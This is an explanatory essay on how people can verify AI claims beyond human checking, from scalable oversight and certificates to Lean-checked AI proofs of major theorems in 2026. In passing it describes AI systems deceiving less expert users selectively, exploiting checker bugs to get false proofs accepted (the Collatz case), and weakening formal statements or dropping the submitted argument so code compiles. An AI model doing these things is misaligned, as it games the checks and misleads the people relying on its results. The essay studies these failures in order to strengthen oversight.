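# AI claims about the world that humans cannot check

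## What it means for a claim to be beyond human checking

AI systems answer questions about mathematics, software, medicine and the future, and the people who ask often have no way to confirm the answers. A language model (a program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce new text) may produce the claim that a theorem holds, that a piece of code has no security hole, or that a city will flood more often in 2060 than it does today. A reader can test some of these answers in a minute and a specialist could test others in a month, but there are a growing number that no one can test. People who act on those have to rely on something else, such as the system's past results or an assessment by a second AI system. AI researchers study the practical side of this problem as scalable oversight, the search for ways that weaker judges can supervise systems that outperform them at a task.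 Part of the theory is much older, because computer scientists have exact results on when checking an answer takes less work than finding it.

### Claims about the world and claims about the speaker

A world-directed claim is an assertion whose truth depends on something other than the speaker. Examples are "8,051 is not a prime number", "this program returns a correctly sorted list, whatever list it receives" and "average sea level will be at least half a metre higher in 2100 than in 2000". A self-claim is an assertion that an AI system makes about its own states, beliefs, intentions, abilities or behaviour, such as "I am not sure of this answer", "I did not look at the answer key" or "I could not break into this network even if I tried". Ordinary sentences often combine the two. "I am 90 percent sure that the theorem is true" contains both a self-claim about confidence and a world-directed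 claim about mathematics, and the theorem may be true even if the system has no such confidence.

The same gap separates being truthful from being honest. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define the two words, and a third that connects them, as rules that hold for every statement S:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
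- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system is truthful if it is both honest, meaning it states only what it believes, and free from delusion, meaning it believes only what is true. Honesty alone is not enough, because an honest system can have false beliefs. A system that never says anything is trivially truthful and honest, so Evans and colleagues also want systems to state true things when asked. They count a system as truthful if it rarely, rather than never, states falsehoods.

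"Truthful AI" argues for truthfulness over honesty as a public standard, partly because truthfulness is easier to check. To check honesty, an examiner has to know what the system believes, and it isn't clear what beliefs, if any, a language model has. An honesty rule also leaves a loophole that the paper calls strategic delusion. If training rewards a system both for a false statement and for honesty, the system can get both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood. To check truthfulness, an examiner only has to compare the statement with the world.

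An AI's claims about the world have seemed easier to check than its claims about itself, mainly because outsiders can inspect what they describe, whereas a self-claim describes states that outsiders cannot observe directly. This advantage may not help when a claim is beyond any human expert. Evans and colleagues compare a person judging a far more capable AI to a hunter-gatherer judging the statement that birds evolved from dinosaurs, or that our galaxy holds hundreds of billions of stars. The stars are there to inspect, but the hunter-gatherer has no telescope and no theory that would make sense of what a telescope showed.

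Because society often doesn't know which statements are false, "Truthful AI" proposes penalising "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that were unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognised as such. Somebody still has to estimate that likelihood, and it is unclear who could do so for a claim above human expertise.

### Checked by whom, at what price, by when

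Verification here means a procedure by which someone other than the claimant finds out whether a claim is true without taking the claimant's word for it. Whether a claim can be verified depends on who is checking it, what resources they have, and how soon they need an answer. An experienced programmer can confirm in an afternoon that a sorting program works, while most of its users could not do so in a year. The deadline can matter as much as the skill. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) gives the example of a novel diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli"), which takes seconds to propose and years to test on a general population. A health ministry planning for the next decade could check that claim, but someone deciding what to buy this week could not.

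A claim that is beyond human checking is the limiting case. No person or group could carry out a suitable procedure for checking it at a price anyone would pay, before the claim matters, and with tools they already have reason to trust. The definition mentions tools because people check very little without them. For example, people use a computer to multiply thousand-digit numbers, and they trust it because of long experience with other calculations.

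The effort needed to check a claim also depends on how many mistakes the checker may make. A journal referee can spend just an afternoon on a paper that took a year to write because editors expect referees to catch only some of the errors. If they faced a ruinous penalty for every error they missed, a review would take months and most referees would decline.

Fields differ a good deal in how easily claims can be checked. Cunningham (2025) writes in *LLM verification* that a complete outsider who makes a breakthrough in mathematics or machine learning can verify it, but that this has historically been much harder in softer disciplines such as economics. When readers have no good way to test the work, they rely on the author's reputation. Cunningham thinks language models may change that because they are getting better at refereeing work as well as writing it, which could shift the balance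 towards people without credentials.

Because some people can check a claim that others can't, an AI system can also deceive selectively. As Evans and colleagues point out, a system that talks to each user separately can give falsehoods to the people who know least about a topic and the truth to those who would notice a falsehood. Experts' ability to check a claim therefore protects everyone else only if the experts see the same claim.

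### Five obstacles

Jan Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the supervisor's task as a yes-or-no classification without access to the ground truth, the correct answer against which one could score a claim. On this view, the correct answer exists but is hard to reach. Five things can prevent the supervisor from reaching it.

1. The check costs too much. Confirming every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay, to use one of Wei's examples.
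2. The check needs expertise that nobody has. An AI system might justify a result with concepts that no human has learned, much as the statement about the galaxy rests on concepts foreign to the hunter-gatherer.
3. The outcome lies far off. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 until 2100.
4. Nobody ever observes the fact. "Unemployment would have been two points higher without the tax cut" describes a counterfactual, something that would have happened had things been different, and no later date will reveal it.
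5. Someone withholds the evidence. A company may announce that its product passed a safety test while keeping the test and the results to itself.

Better tools help most when the obstacle to checking a claim is the amount of work involved. A checker can often put in the effort once and make every later check easy. Wei gives two examples: an answer key makes it trivial to mark a competition problem, and a thorough set of test cases spares a programmer from reading someone else's code line by line. AI systems can take over much of the remaining work, so checks that are merely laborious will probably become routine sooner than the other kinds. But some checks are so long that no plausible machine would finish them, and then only a better method helps.

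People can partly overcome a lack of expertise. If a difficult argument can be broken into small steps, each within someone's competence, people can divide the work and check all of it. If it cannot, an AI assistant can still translate the argument into familiar terms, but the human cannot judge whether the translation is faithful either.

No instrument lets people check a claim about the year 2100 before then. Some slow outcomes have faster proxies, as when a laboratory tests a drug on cells before anyone tests it on patients, but a proxy checks a different claim, and it may be unclear how well that claim represents the original. People can deal with the delay by recording the claim and waiting. A strategy memo that nobody can evaluate today may be easy to evaluate in six months, when its predictions have come true or not.

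Counterfactuals have no date on which they can be checked. Economists compare places that had the tax cut with similar places that did not, and better data will improve the comparison, but the result remains an inference about something that never happened. Withheld evidence is the most ordinary and least technical of the five obstacles. Laws, contracts and auditors remove it. Cryptographic methods can help a little by letting a claimant demonstrate a property of some data without revealing the data, though someone must still establish that the data are genuine.

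### Why finding and checking can differ

The obvious way to find the factors of 8,051 is to divide it by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7. The twenty-third prime, 83, divides it evenly and gives the other factor, 97. Someone who already has both factors can confirm them with a single multiplication. The difference between twenty-three steps and one is small, but it grows rapidly as the numbers get larger.

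Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, imagines two primes of 1,000 digits each. Checking that a proposed pair gives the right product takes about a million single-digit multiplications by the schoolroom method, which a computer can do in a split second. Finding the pair from the product by trial division would mean trying all the smaller primes first, and there are more than 10<sup>995</sup> of them. A machine that tried a billion billion every second would need over 10<sup>976</sup> seconds, and the universe is less than 10<sup>18</sup> seconds old. Much better methods are known, but no published method comes near to factoring such a product on an ordinary computer, and the security of much internet traffic depends on that.

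The two factors are a certificate, meaning extra material supplied with a claim that makes checking it much easier than finding the answer. If the factors multiply to the right number, the checker does not need to know how the claimant found them, or whether the claimant is competent or well-meaning.

In computer science, P is roughly the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Most specialists believe that the two classes differ, which would mean that some problems with quickly checkable answers have no quick solution, but the question is still open. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre that publishes a textbook on the subject, explains the distinction because oversight depends on a similar one. People can supervise work they could not have produced only if judging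 it is easier than producing it.

The evidence needed to check a claim depends on the claim's logical form. If an AI system claims that a program crashes on a certain input, anyone can run the program on that input and see whether it crashes. A claim that the program has no flaws is harder to check because it covers every possible input, so one test can't establish it, and usually many tests can't either. A program that takes a 64-bit number as its input has about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

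Checking a random sample is unlikely to find a flaw that appears only in rare cases. The University of Waterloo course slides *W13 Review* give the example of a block of code that runs only when a scrambled version of the input (its hash) equals 10. If the hash spreads inputs evenly over 2<sup>32</sup> values, a million random tests have about one chance in 4,300 of running that block even once. An attacker would plant a flaw in such a block, since they need only one good hiding place and the defender has to search everywhere.

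Some claims about all cases have short certificates. For example, "97 is prime" means that no whole number between 1 and 97 divides 97, and the number 5 serves as a certificate. When 5 is raised to the powers 96, 48 and 32 and each result is divided by 97, the remainders are 1, 96 and 35. Because the remainder is 1 for the power 96 but not for 48 or 32, the powers of 5 go through 96 different remainders before they repeat. None of these remainders shares a factor greater than 1 with 97. They must be all the numbers from 1 to 96, so 97 is prime. These three calculations replace a search through every candidate because a general argument covers all the cases at once. A formal proof, which a computer can check step by step, does the same for far larger claims.

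For programs, this has a hard limit. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. People can still prove particular programs correct, and doing so is easier when the program's author helps. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato distinguish a tool that must discover true assertions about a program from one that only checks assertions already written down, and they give a precise sense in which discovery is harder. Assertions supplied with the program help a checker in the same way as the factors.

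### Whether checking is easier in general

Wei calls the gap between solving and checking the "asymmetry of verification" and finds it in many tasks. Sudoku puzzles take far longer to solve than to check. Engineers need years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but a layperson can quickly tell whether the site works. Wei also notes that the gap can disappear or reverse. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do, and an essay or a diet can be harder to check than to produce.

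Wei derives a "verifier's law" from this asymmetry: the easier it is to verify success at a task, the easier it is to train an AI system to perform it. This is because in reinforcement learning, a system makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Each attempt must be checked, so training works best when people agree on what a good solution is, checks take seconds, many checks can run at once, the results closely track real quality, and solutions can be ranked rather than only passed or failed. Google's AlphaEvolve takes advantage of all these properties by proposing solutions, scoring them and improving on the best. One problem it worked on was finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side one. Wei expected AI to solve every solvable problem with these properties within a few years.

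Karpathy has similarly argued that AI progresses rapidly on verifiable tasks, perhaps past the best experts, while progress on other tasks must rely on imitation or on skills that happen to carry over. If he is right, claims that nobody can check come disproportionately from the areas where training had the weakest feedback, and a system's brilliant record in mathematics is only limited evidence of its judgment about strategy. The same does not apply to every claim that users cannot check, because a developer with an answer key can train a system thoroughly on questions whose answers the user could never confirm.

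Verifying a solution is not always easier than generating one, although this is a popular belief. People who hold it tend to think of sudoku, passwords and equations. These are problems in NP, a class defined by having solutions that are easy to check, so they don't show that checking is easier in general. Outside that class, checking can be harder than generating. For example, anyone can write a one-line program that stops, but no method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop.

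The halting example is a little unfair because it compares writing one convenient program with judging every possible program. Someone who writes a program that halts usually knows why it halts. A buyer can demand that reason along with the program, and reject any program that comes without a reason clear enough to follow. In the worst case, a checker who knows the author's method can repeat it, so checking takes no more work than writing the program did.

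But this defence assumes that whoever supplies the product also supplies the reason. If someone multiplies two secret primes and announces that the result has exactly two prime factors, they know this because they made the number that way. A stranger who receives only the number has to factor it, but one who also receives the primes can check the claim easily. The primes serve as a certificate, and the disagreement over whether checking is easier than finding is largely about whether a certificate exists and whether the claimant will supply it.

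People still disagree about whether humans can check claims when someone is trying to deceive them. Optimists note that a claimed security flaw is usually easy to confirm by carrying out the attack, so one AI system can look for another's mistakes. In contests for code that looks innocent but behaves badly, laypeople can often see the trick in a winning entry soon after someone points it out. Pessimists answer that flaws nobody could recognise would never appear in anyone's collection of examples. That is fair, but one can look for flaws that take an expert ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and a shortage of those would be some evidence for the optimists. The pessimists' better argument is that, although an AI system that keeps finding flaws will improve the product, its failure to find more does not show that none remain.

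In the website example, whether a layperson can check a claim depends on the property it describes. They can tell that pages load and photographs appear, but not whether the site leaks its users' passwords. The claim that it doesn't leak them has the "no flaw exists" form. Wei is right about visible properties, but the objection concerns hidden ones, which many safety claims are about.

### Cases that strain the list

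*Benchmarking Real Work* calls a task fuzzy to the degree that it is hard to evaluate, and separates two sources of fuzziness. Either the goal is unclear, or the goal is clear but it is hard to tell whether anyone has achieved it. The five obstacles describe only the second. "This is a good statement of our company's culture" may face none of them and still be uncheckable, because its author has not settled what "good" means. Such a claim lacks a specification, the precise statement of what a thing is supposed to do or establish. As the University of Waterloo slides put it, "You can only verify what you have specified." The five obstacles therefore apply only to claims definite enough to be true or false, which many impressive-sounding assertions are not.

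Some claims are hard to check because testing them is dangerous. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, discusses tasks that are "unsafe to verify". The most direct test of a drug, for example, is to give it to a patient, who may die of it. The note compares this with training an AI system to make money. One could score the system on a pretend portfolio, then on a real one, then on the value of a whole company. Each stage is riskier than the one before, but each gives usable information. No similar series of tests may exist for the claim that a superhuman AI system has safe aims. The direct test is to release the system, and if the claim is false, nobody may survive to record the result. Danger could be grouped with expense if we count damage as well as money, but it fits poorly there because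 having more money doesn't help the checker.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria and which humans misjudge systematically. Checkers who lack expertise in this way reach a wrong verdict and feel sure of it, whereas without a check people would at least know that they don't know. Adding more checkers helps only if their errors are independent. Suppose that each of eleven reviewers misjudges a claim 30 percent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is wrong in about 8 percent of cases. If all eleven share the same blind spot, the majority is wrong in 30 percent of cases, as often as a single reviewer, and their agreement makes the mistake look well supported.

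### Knowing that and understanding why

A check can show that a claim is true without showing why, as when a student compares an answer with the key. If a large trial showed that people who eat only bison and broccoli live longer, doctors would know that the diet works and could recommend it, but they would not know whether beef could replace the bison. Understanding why a result holds lets people apply it to new cases or notice the conditions under which it will stop holding. Someone who needs to use a claim only once, in the exact form in which it was tested, may only need to know that it is true.

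The distinction matters for AI because some of the available evidence can justify believing a claim without helping anyone understand it. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. A person who cannot follow an argument might still learn that the system behind it has been right in nearly all similar cases, or that its training gave it no reason to deceive. That person could then have good grounds to believe the conclusion without understanding it any better.

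People can also feel that they understand something when the explanation is false. A fluent account of why the diet works would persuade many readers before any trial had begun. Evans and colleagues want AI systems to avoid such explanations, which sound plausible but rest on false premises. A reader who has followed every sentence of one has checked only that it is consistent, and a false explanation can be consistent too.

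## Computer-checked proofs that no one can read

A formal proof of a mathematical claim spells out every step so completely that a program can check the whole argument without any understanding of the subject. For decades people wrote these proofs by hand, which was slow. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack equal spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its AI system had written in 11 days.

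Nobody will read 13 million lines of code, so anyone who accepts the result relies on the program that checked it. Whether that is wise depends on what the program checks and what people still have to check.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, software in which people or AI systems write proofs in a formal language. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while at Microsoft. Most projects build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors.

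A theorem in Lean has two parts. The statement is code that expresses the claim, for example that *n* + 0 = *n* for every natural number *n*. The proof is also code, and may be one instruction or many thousands of lines. Lean's elaborator expands both into fully explicit expressions. Lean's logic, a form of type theory, treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, much as 7 is an object of the type "natural number". A program can therefore check a proof mechanically, by confirming that the proof's expression has the statement as its type.

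The kernel is the program that checks the proof. It checks only the finished expression, so the check works even if the elaborator has bugs or the proof's author is a dishonest AI system. *Lean*, Subramanian's (2026) notes on a lecture at MIT, describes this design as a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proof terms. The factors of a large number can likewise be checked without trusting whoever found them.

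Every proof starts from unproved axioms. Lean has three standard ones, which are roughly these: statements that imply each other are equal, one can pick a member from any non-empty collection, and related objects become equal when one groups them into classes. A user can declare further axioms, including false ones, so a careful reader uses Lean to print the axioms that a theorem depends on. A user can also write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and the file will still compile, but the placeholder appears in the printed list.

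According to the official Lean manual, the check on an accepted proof is meaningful if the formal statement corresponds to what people intended by it and whoever wrote the imported libraries was honest. The kernel can establish that a statement follows from the axioms, but it can't check whether the statement expresses what people meant.

### The Riemann proof and four questions

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how the prime numbers are distributed. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives a version for non-specialists, in which the number of primes up to *n* differs from its expected value by little more than the square root of *n*. The difference would be about that large if each number *x* were prime by chance, with probability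 1/ln *x*.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, made with the company's model Claude, that also covers a family of related functions. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, it consisted of 175,187 Lean modules (files of code) with about 17 million lines, and it came with no human-readable paper. Someone who read one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish and would still understand very little of the proof.

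Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published a guide to judging this kind of release on his blog, Xena. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) lists four questions to ask about a Lean project, especially one written by an AI system. Does the statement in Lean mean what mathematicians mean by the theorem? Does Lean compile all the files without errors? Is the advertised theorem really the one they prove? And does the proof work only because of a bug in the kernel? In a joint statement of 21 November, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities declared all four criteria satisfied.

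Buzzard's example of a bad statement is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It says that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, the sum *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> is different from *c*<sup>*n*</sup>. The statement looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and the two sides are equal when *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 and *n* = 3. Lean still compiles the statement, because a false statement can be well formed, but it will never compile a proof of it.

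This mistake is harmless, since nobody could have announced a proof. Mistakes that make the statement too weak are dangerous. Suppose the author had correctly required the numbers to be positive but had also added the condition *a* = *b*. The result would be a true theorem with a short proof, because it is equivalent to the *n*th root of 2 being irrational. The kernel would accept the proof, and a careless reader would think that Fermat's Last Theorem was easy to prove.

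The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it. In that version, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor of the form −2(*n* + 1) for a natural number *n*, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The natural numbers start at zero, so the "*n* + 1" makes the excluded list begin with −2, −4 and −6, where the function has well-known zeros. The zeta function has no value at 1 in ordinary mathematics, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one and the statement excludes that point. A number theorist who knows some Lean can check all this quickly.

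Compiling the code took hardware more than expertise. Buzzard had already faced this problem with the Fermat proof, which used up an ordinary computer's memory. He declined to comment on that proof until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. On the day of the release, Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules had compiled without errors. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled them and obtained the same exported proof.

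Code can compile without proving the advertised theorem, because a large project can change the meaning of a symbol along the way. In *A better Lean checker*, Rute (2025) redefined the plus sign as multiplication in one line and then "proved" in the next that 1 + 0 = 0. Lean's usual tools accepted the proof and displayed the theorem in that misleading form. A project with 17 million lines could contain a subtler trick.

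A tool called Comparator guards against this. A trusted person writes a short file containing only the theorem's statement and a placeholder for its proof. According to Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, the user then names the theorem, the file that supposedly proves it and the axioms it may use. For the Riemann hypothesis, volunteers wrote a statement file that imported only Mathlib, and two independent comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement. Sutherland also checked that the 8,322 Mathlib files behind the proof matched the official copies byte for byte, so nobody had altered the definition of the zeta function. The theorem depended only on the three standard axioms.

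The volunteers exported the proof as inert data, which no malicious code in the source files could reach. They then ran several checkers on it, written by different people in different programming languages, so that they did not have to rely on a single kernel. A checker called nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another, con-leche, went through 1,468,418 declarations in just over three minutes. Sutherland had to use a newer version of con-leche because the one that shipped with Lean at the time could not handle one of the proof's type definitions and stopped without producing a result.

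Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, a programming tool built on the same family of models that had helped write the proof. Michael Rubinstein also used it in a separate check at the University of Waterloo. In both cases the model only launched fixed programs. The overlap would be worrying if a model had been used to decide whether the proof was correct. Both mathematicians published what others need to repeat the runs.

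The proof has since become much easier to check. On 25 November Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful server, whereas a 12-core machine with 24 gigabytes of memory can build the new one in an hour or two if it already has Mathlib. Volunteers had earlier tried to shorten the original by deleting unused code but found only about 8 percent to remove, so the reduction came from rewriting the argument. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six kernels accepted the short version.

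### When the kernel is wrong

An AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture prompted Buzzard's question about kernel bugs. Ramana Kumar published it on 25 July 2026, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving any positive whole number when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, eventually gives 1. Kumar's code relied on a bug in Lean's kernel, so it did not refute the conjecture. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains the bug.

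Lean users can define a new type by listing the ways to build its members. The definition can be nested, meaning that it mentions the new type inside another one, as when a tree consists of a list of smaller trees. The kernel processes a nested definition by generating an auxiliary type. This auxiliary type left out any parameters that the building rules didn't use, so the kernel never checked them. A user could put a malformed expression there and use it to derive False, a statement that no consistent system can prove. Since every statement follows from False, the same method could have proved the Riemann hypothesis or its negation.

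Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because the elaborator catches malformed expressions. Triggering it required a program that passed the definition directly to the kernel. An honest mathematician is unlikely to do that by accident, but an AI system that searches for anything the checker will accept might. Kiran Gopinathan reported a minimal version of the problem on 28 July, and de Moura's team had a fix ready one hour later.

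Nanoda, the main independent checker, had also accepted the false proof, but because of a different bug. It failed to verify a type name in another kind of expression, and the false proof used an expression that got past both checkers. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week earlier, but the test used a week-old copy without the fix. A third checker, lean4lean, was exposed to the original bug because its handling of such definitions is ported from the official kernel.

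Lean4lean shows how checkers lose their independence when one program copies from another. Nanoda's case is more troubling because its mistake was independent, and that didn't help. Independence protects against accidental errors, but someone who can study both programs can build a proof that exploits the errors in both. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

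In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, reports that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless somebody asked it to. But AI systems have become very good at finding such bugs, and he concludes that the real fix is a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness.

Claude wrote both that checker, con-leche, and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that any body of Lean code con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning an interpretation under which everything in it holds. False has no model, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of False. This rules out programming slips like the one in July and also answers doubts about whether Lean's logic is consistent.

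*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) lists what must still be trusted. The proof assumes that set theory is consistent, which few mathematicians worry about. The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's own proof, which makes the argument slightly circular. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program might also have bugs. To guard against these, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and to prove that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would now have to affect two unrelated compilers in the same way to go unnoticed. The remaining worry is size, since one Lean project already exceeds 50 million lines and Lean users are drafting proposals for libraries of over a billion. De Moura says that the present method of external checking will not scale that far.

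### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The Riemann proof received more scrutiny in a day than most papers ever receive. A better test of ordinary practice is the collection of 722 mathematics papers that the AI company OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. Its models had worked on each result for an average of three hours, according to the mathematician Benjamin Friedman's essay *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026).

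Around 45 percent of the papers came with Lean code, by the Xena post's estimate, although the same post later gives the number as 290, which would be 40 percent. For around 38 of the 290, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, a respectable but different result. Someone who saw "includes Lean code" beside the title and assumed that the main theorem had been checked would have been wrong, as they would for about one in eight of the papers with Lean code.

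Three papers have been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. More broadly, Aaronson observes that no AI result with a Lean certificate has needed retraction so far, while several without one have. I would not rely on the OpenAI numbers alone for this.

If the 290 papers with code were retracted at the same rate as those without, about two retractions would be expected, and there would be none about 13 percent of the time by chance. The way the kernel works is a better reason for confidence. Buzzard sees no reason to think any of the four tests would fail, but points out that for many of the papers nobody has yet run all four.

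### Reading the statement

Once several kernels agree, most of the remaining risk is of an error in the statement or the definitions it uses. Stating the Riemann hypothesis took only a few lines on top of a library that people already trusted. Other famous problems are much harder to state. Mathlib lacks several of the concepts behind the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, so a proposed Lean version needs over 10,000 lines of code just to state the conjecture.

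The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the relevant definitions, including those of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked these definitions carefully, and he considers the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that they are right.

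The proof is itself some evidence that the library's definitions are correct, although that sounds circular. If the library had described one sporadic group wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no proof would exist. The proof is weaker evidence against definitions that are too broad. If an entry on the list accidentally covered a huge range of groups, the theorem would be easier to prove, and the proof would not be evidence that the definitions were correct. A person still has to read the 5,600 lines, or at least check them for definitions that are too broad.

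Small slips are common. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) catalogues them in collections of Lean problems that developers use to test AI systems. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. This unintentionally changed the meaning of several problems. One formal statement included an inequality but omitted the question of when its two sides are equal. AI systems that translate whole theories make similar errors. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), the system sometimes assumed structure that the theorem was supposed to derive. The proofs were valid, so human reviewers had to catch these errors by reading for meaning.

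Good record-keeping helps. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes how AI agents formalized a result in quantum complexity theory. The agents had to file a note whenever the Lean code and the paper they were formalizing seemed to disagree, instead of weakening a statement until it compiled. They filed 25 notes in about six weeks. Nine were false alarms, thirteen led to repairs of the formal version, and three led to corrections of formal theorem statements.

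### A committee for Yang–Mills

The Yang–Mills result of October 2026 shows what happens when nobody has agreed on the formal statement in advance. Yang–Mills theory, which dates from 1954, describes among other things the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used its quantum version for decades, but nobody had shown that it is a well-defined mathematical object in four dimensions. OpenAI's system proved that it is, and the proof came in Lean. (The Millennium Prize problem on the subject also asks for a property called the mass gap, which is still open.)

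Five experts reviewed the proof: Michael Douglas, David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote on 3 November, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that their task was to check that the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They did not need to follow the proof line by line, because a computer does that.

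The reading showed that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory, Douglas and colleagues report in their statement of 25 November. A kernel could not have detected this, because the weaker theorem was true and its proof was valid. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The committee also checked attribution, which a kernel does not do, and found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction builds on.

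Volunteers had cleared the Riemann proof in about a day, while this review took roughly a month and needed people who knew both the physics and the mathematics. The reviews differed because number theorists had long agreed on a one-sentence statement of the Riemann hypothesis, whereas deciding whether something counts as Yang–Mills theory requires judgment about which properties such a theory must have. The length of the proofs had little to do with it. Outsiders could not join in for most of that month because the committee withheld the materials. After complaints, it released everything it still held, marked as unassessed.

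### The prose argument is a separate claim

AI companies often publish a formal proof together with an ordinary paper, and readers naturally assume that the formal proof certifies the paper. The best-studied case is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. It shows that, under a smooth external force, a flow that starts out smooth can develop infinite values in finite time. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), OpenAI released a 166-page manuscript and a Lean project on 8 September 2026. AI agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours, and formalising and checking the result took another 17 hours.

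Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two documents and found that they differ. Their first, toy example is the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1, which is never negative when *x* ≥ −1 because it equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). They gave an AI system a wrong proof that factored it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked it to translate that proof into Lean. The system returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, so the Lean proof did not verify the argument they had submitted.

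In the Navier–Stokes paper, one lemma bounds the first *m* derivatives of a solution using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs *m* + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the code reach different bounds on a pressure term by substantially different methods. Bastounis and colleagues object that nobody can cite the code as evidence for the paper's intermediate steps, though they accept that it establishes the main theorem and do not say that the paper is wrong at either point. The code differs from the paper because the AI system only needed Lean to accept some proof of the final theorem, and nothing rewarded it for preserving the written argument.

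They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, so no algorithm can faithfully translate every possible text. A particular paper may still be manageable, as their own comparison shows, though they describe that work as delicate and very time-consuming.

Someone who builds on the main theorem can rely on the kernel, but someone who borrows the lemma with *m* + 4 derivatives is relying on the prose, and AI-written prose is less dependable. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes an AI reviewer, OSVerify, that examined 11 OpenAI preprints, each on a central problem of its field, and found nontrivial mistakes in all of them. Experts confirmed the mistakes, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), although the main conclusions survived revision. The same notes describe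 a faulty proof that an AI system repaired. Three further AI reviews found nothing wrong with the repaired proof, but OSVerify then found an error that broke it.

Formalisation can also expose such errors if somebody compares the results with the paper. An AI system put almost all of *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) into Lean at the author's request. On the second day, it found and repaired gaps that several AI reviews had missed. The first complete Lean version still contained assumptions that were not in the paper, which the author discovered only by comparing the two.

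### Whether a proof has to be understood

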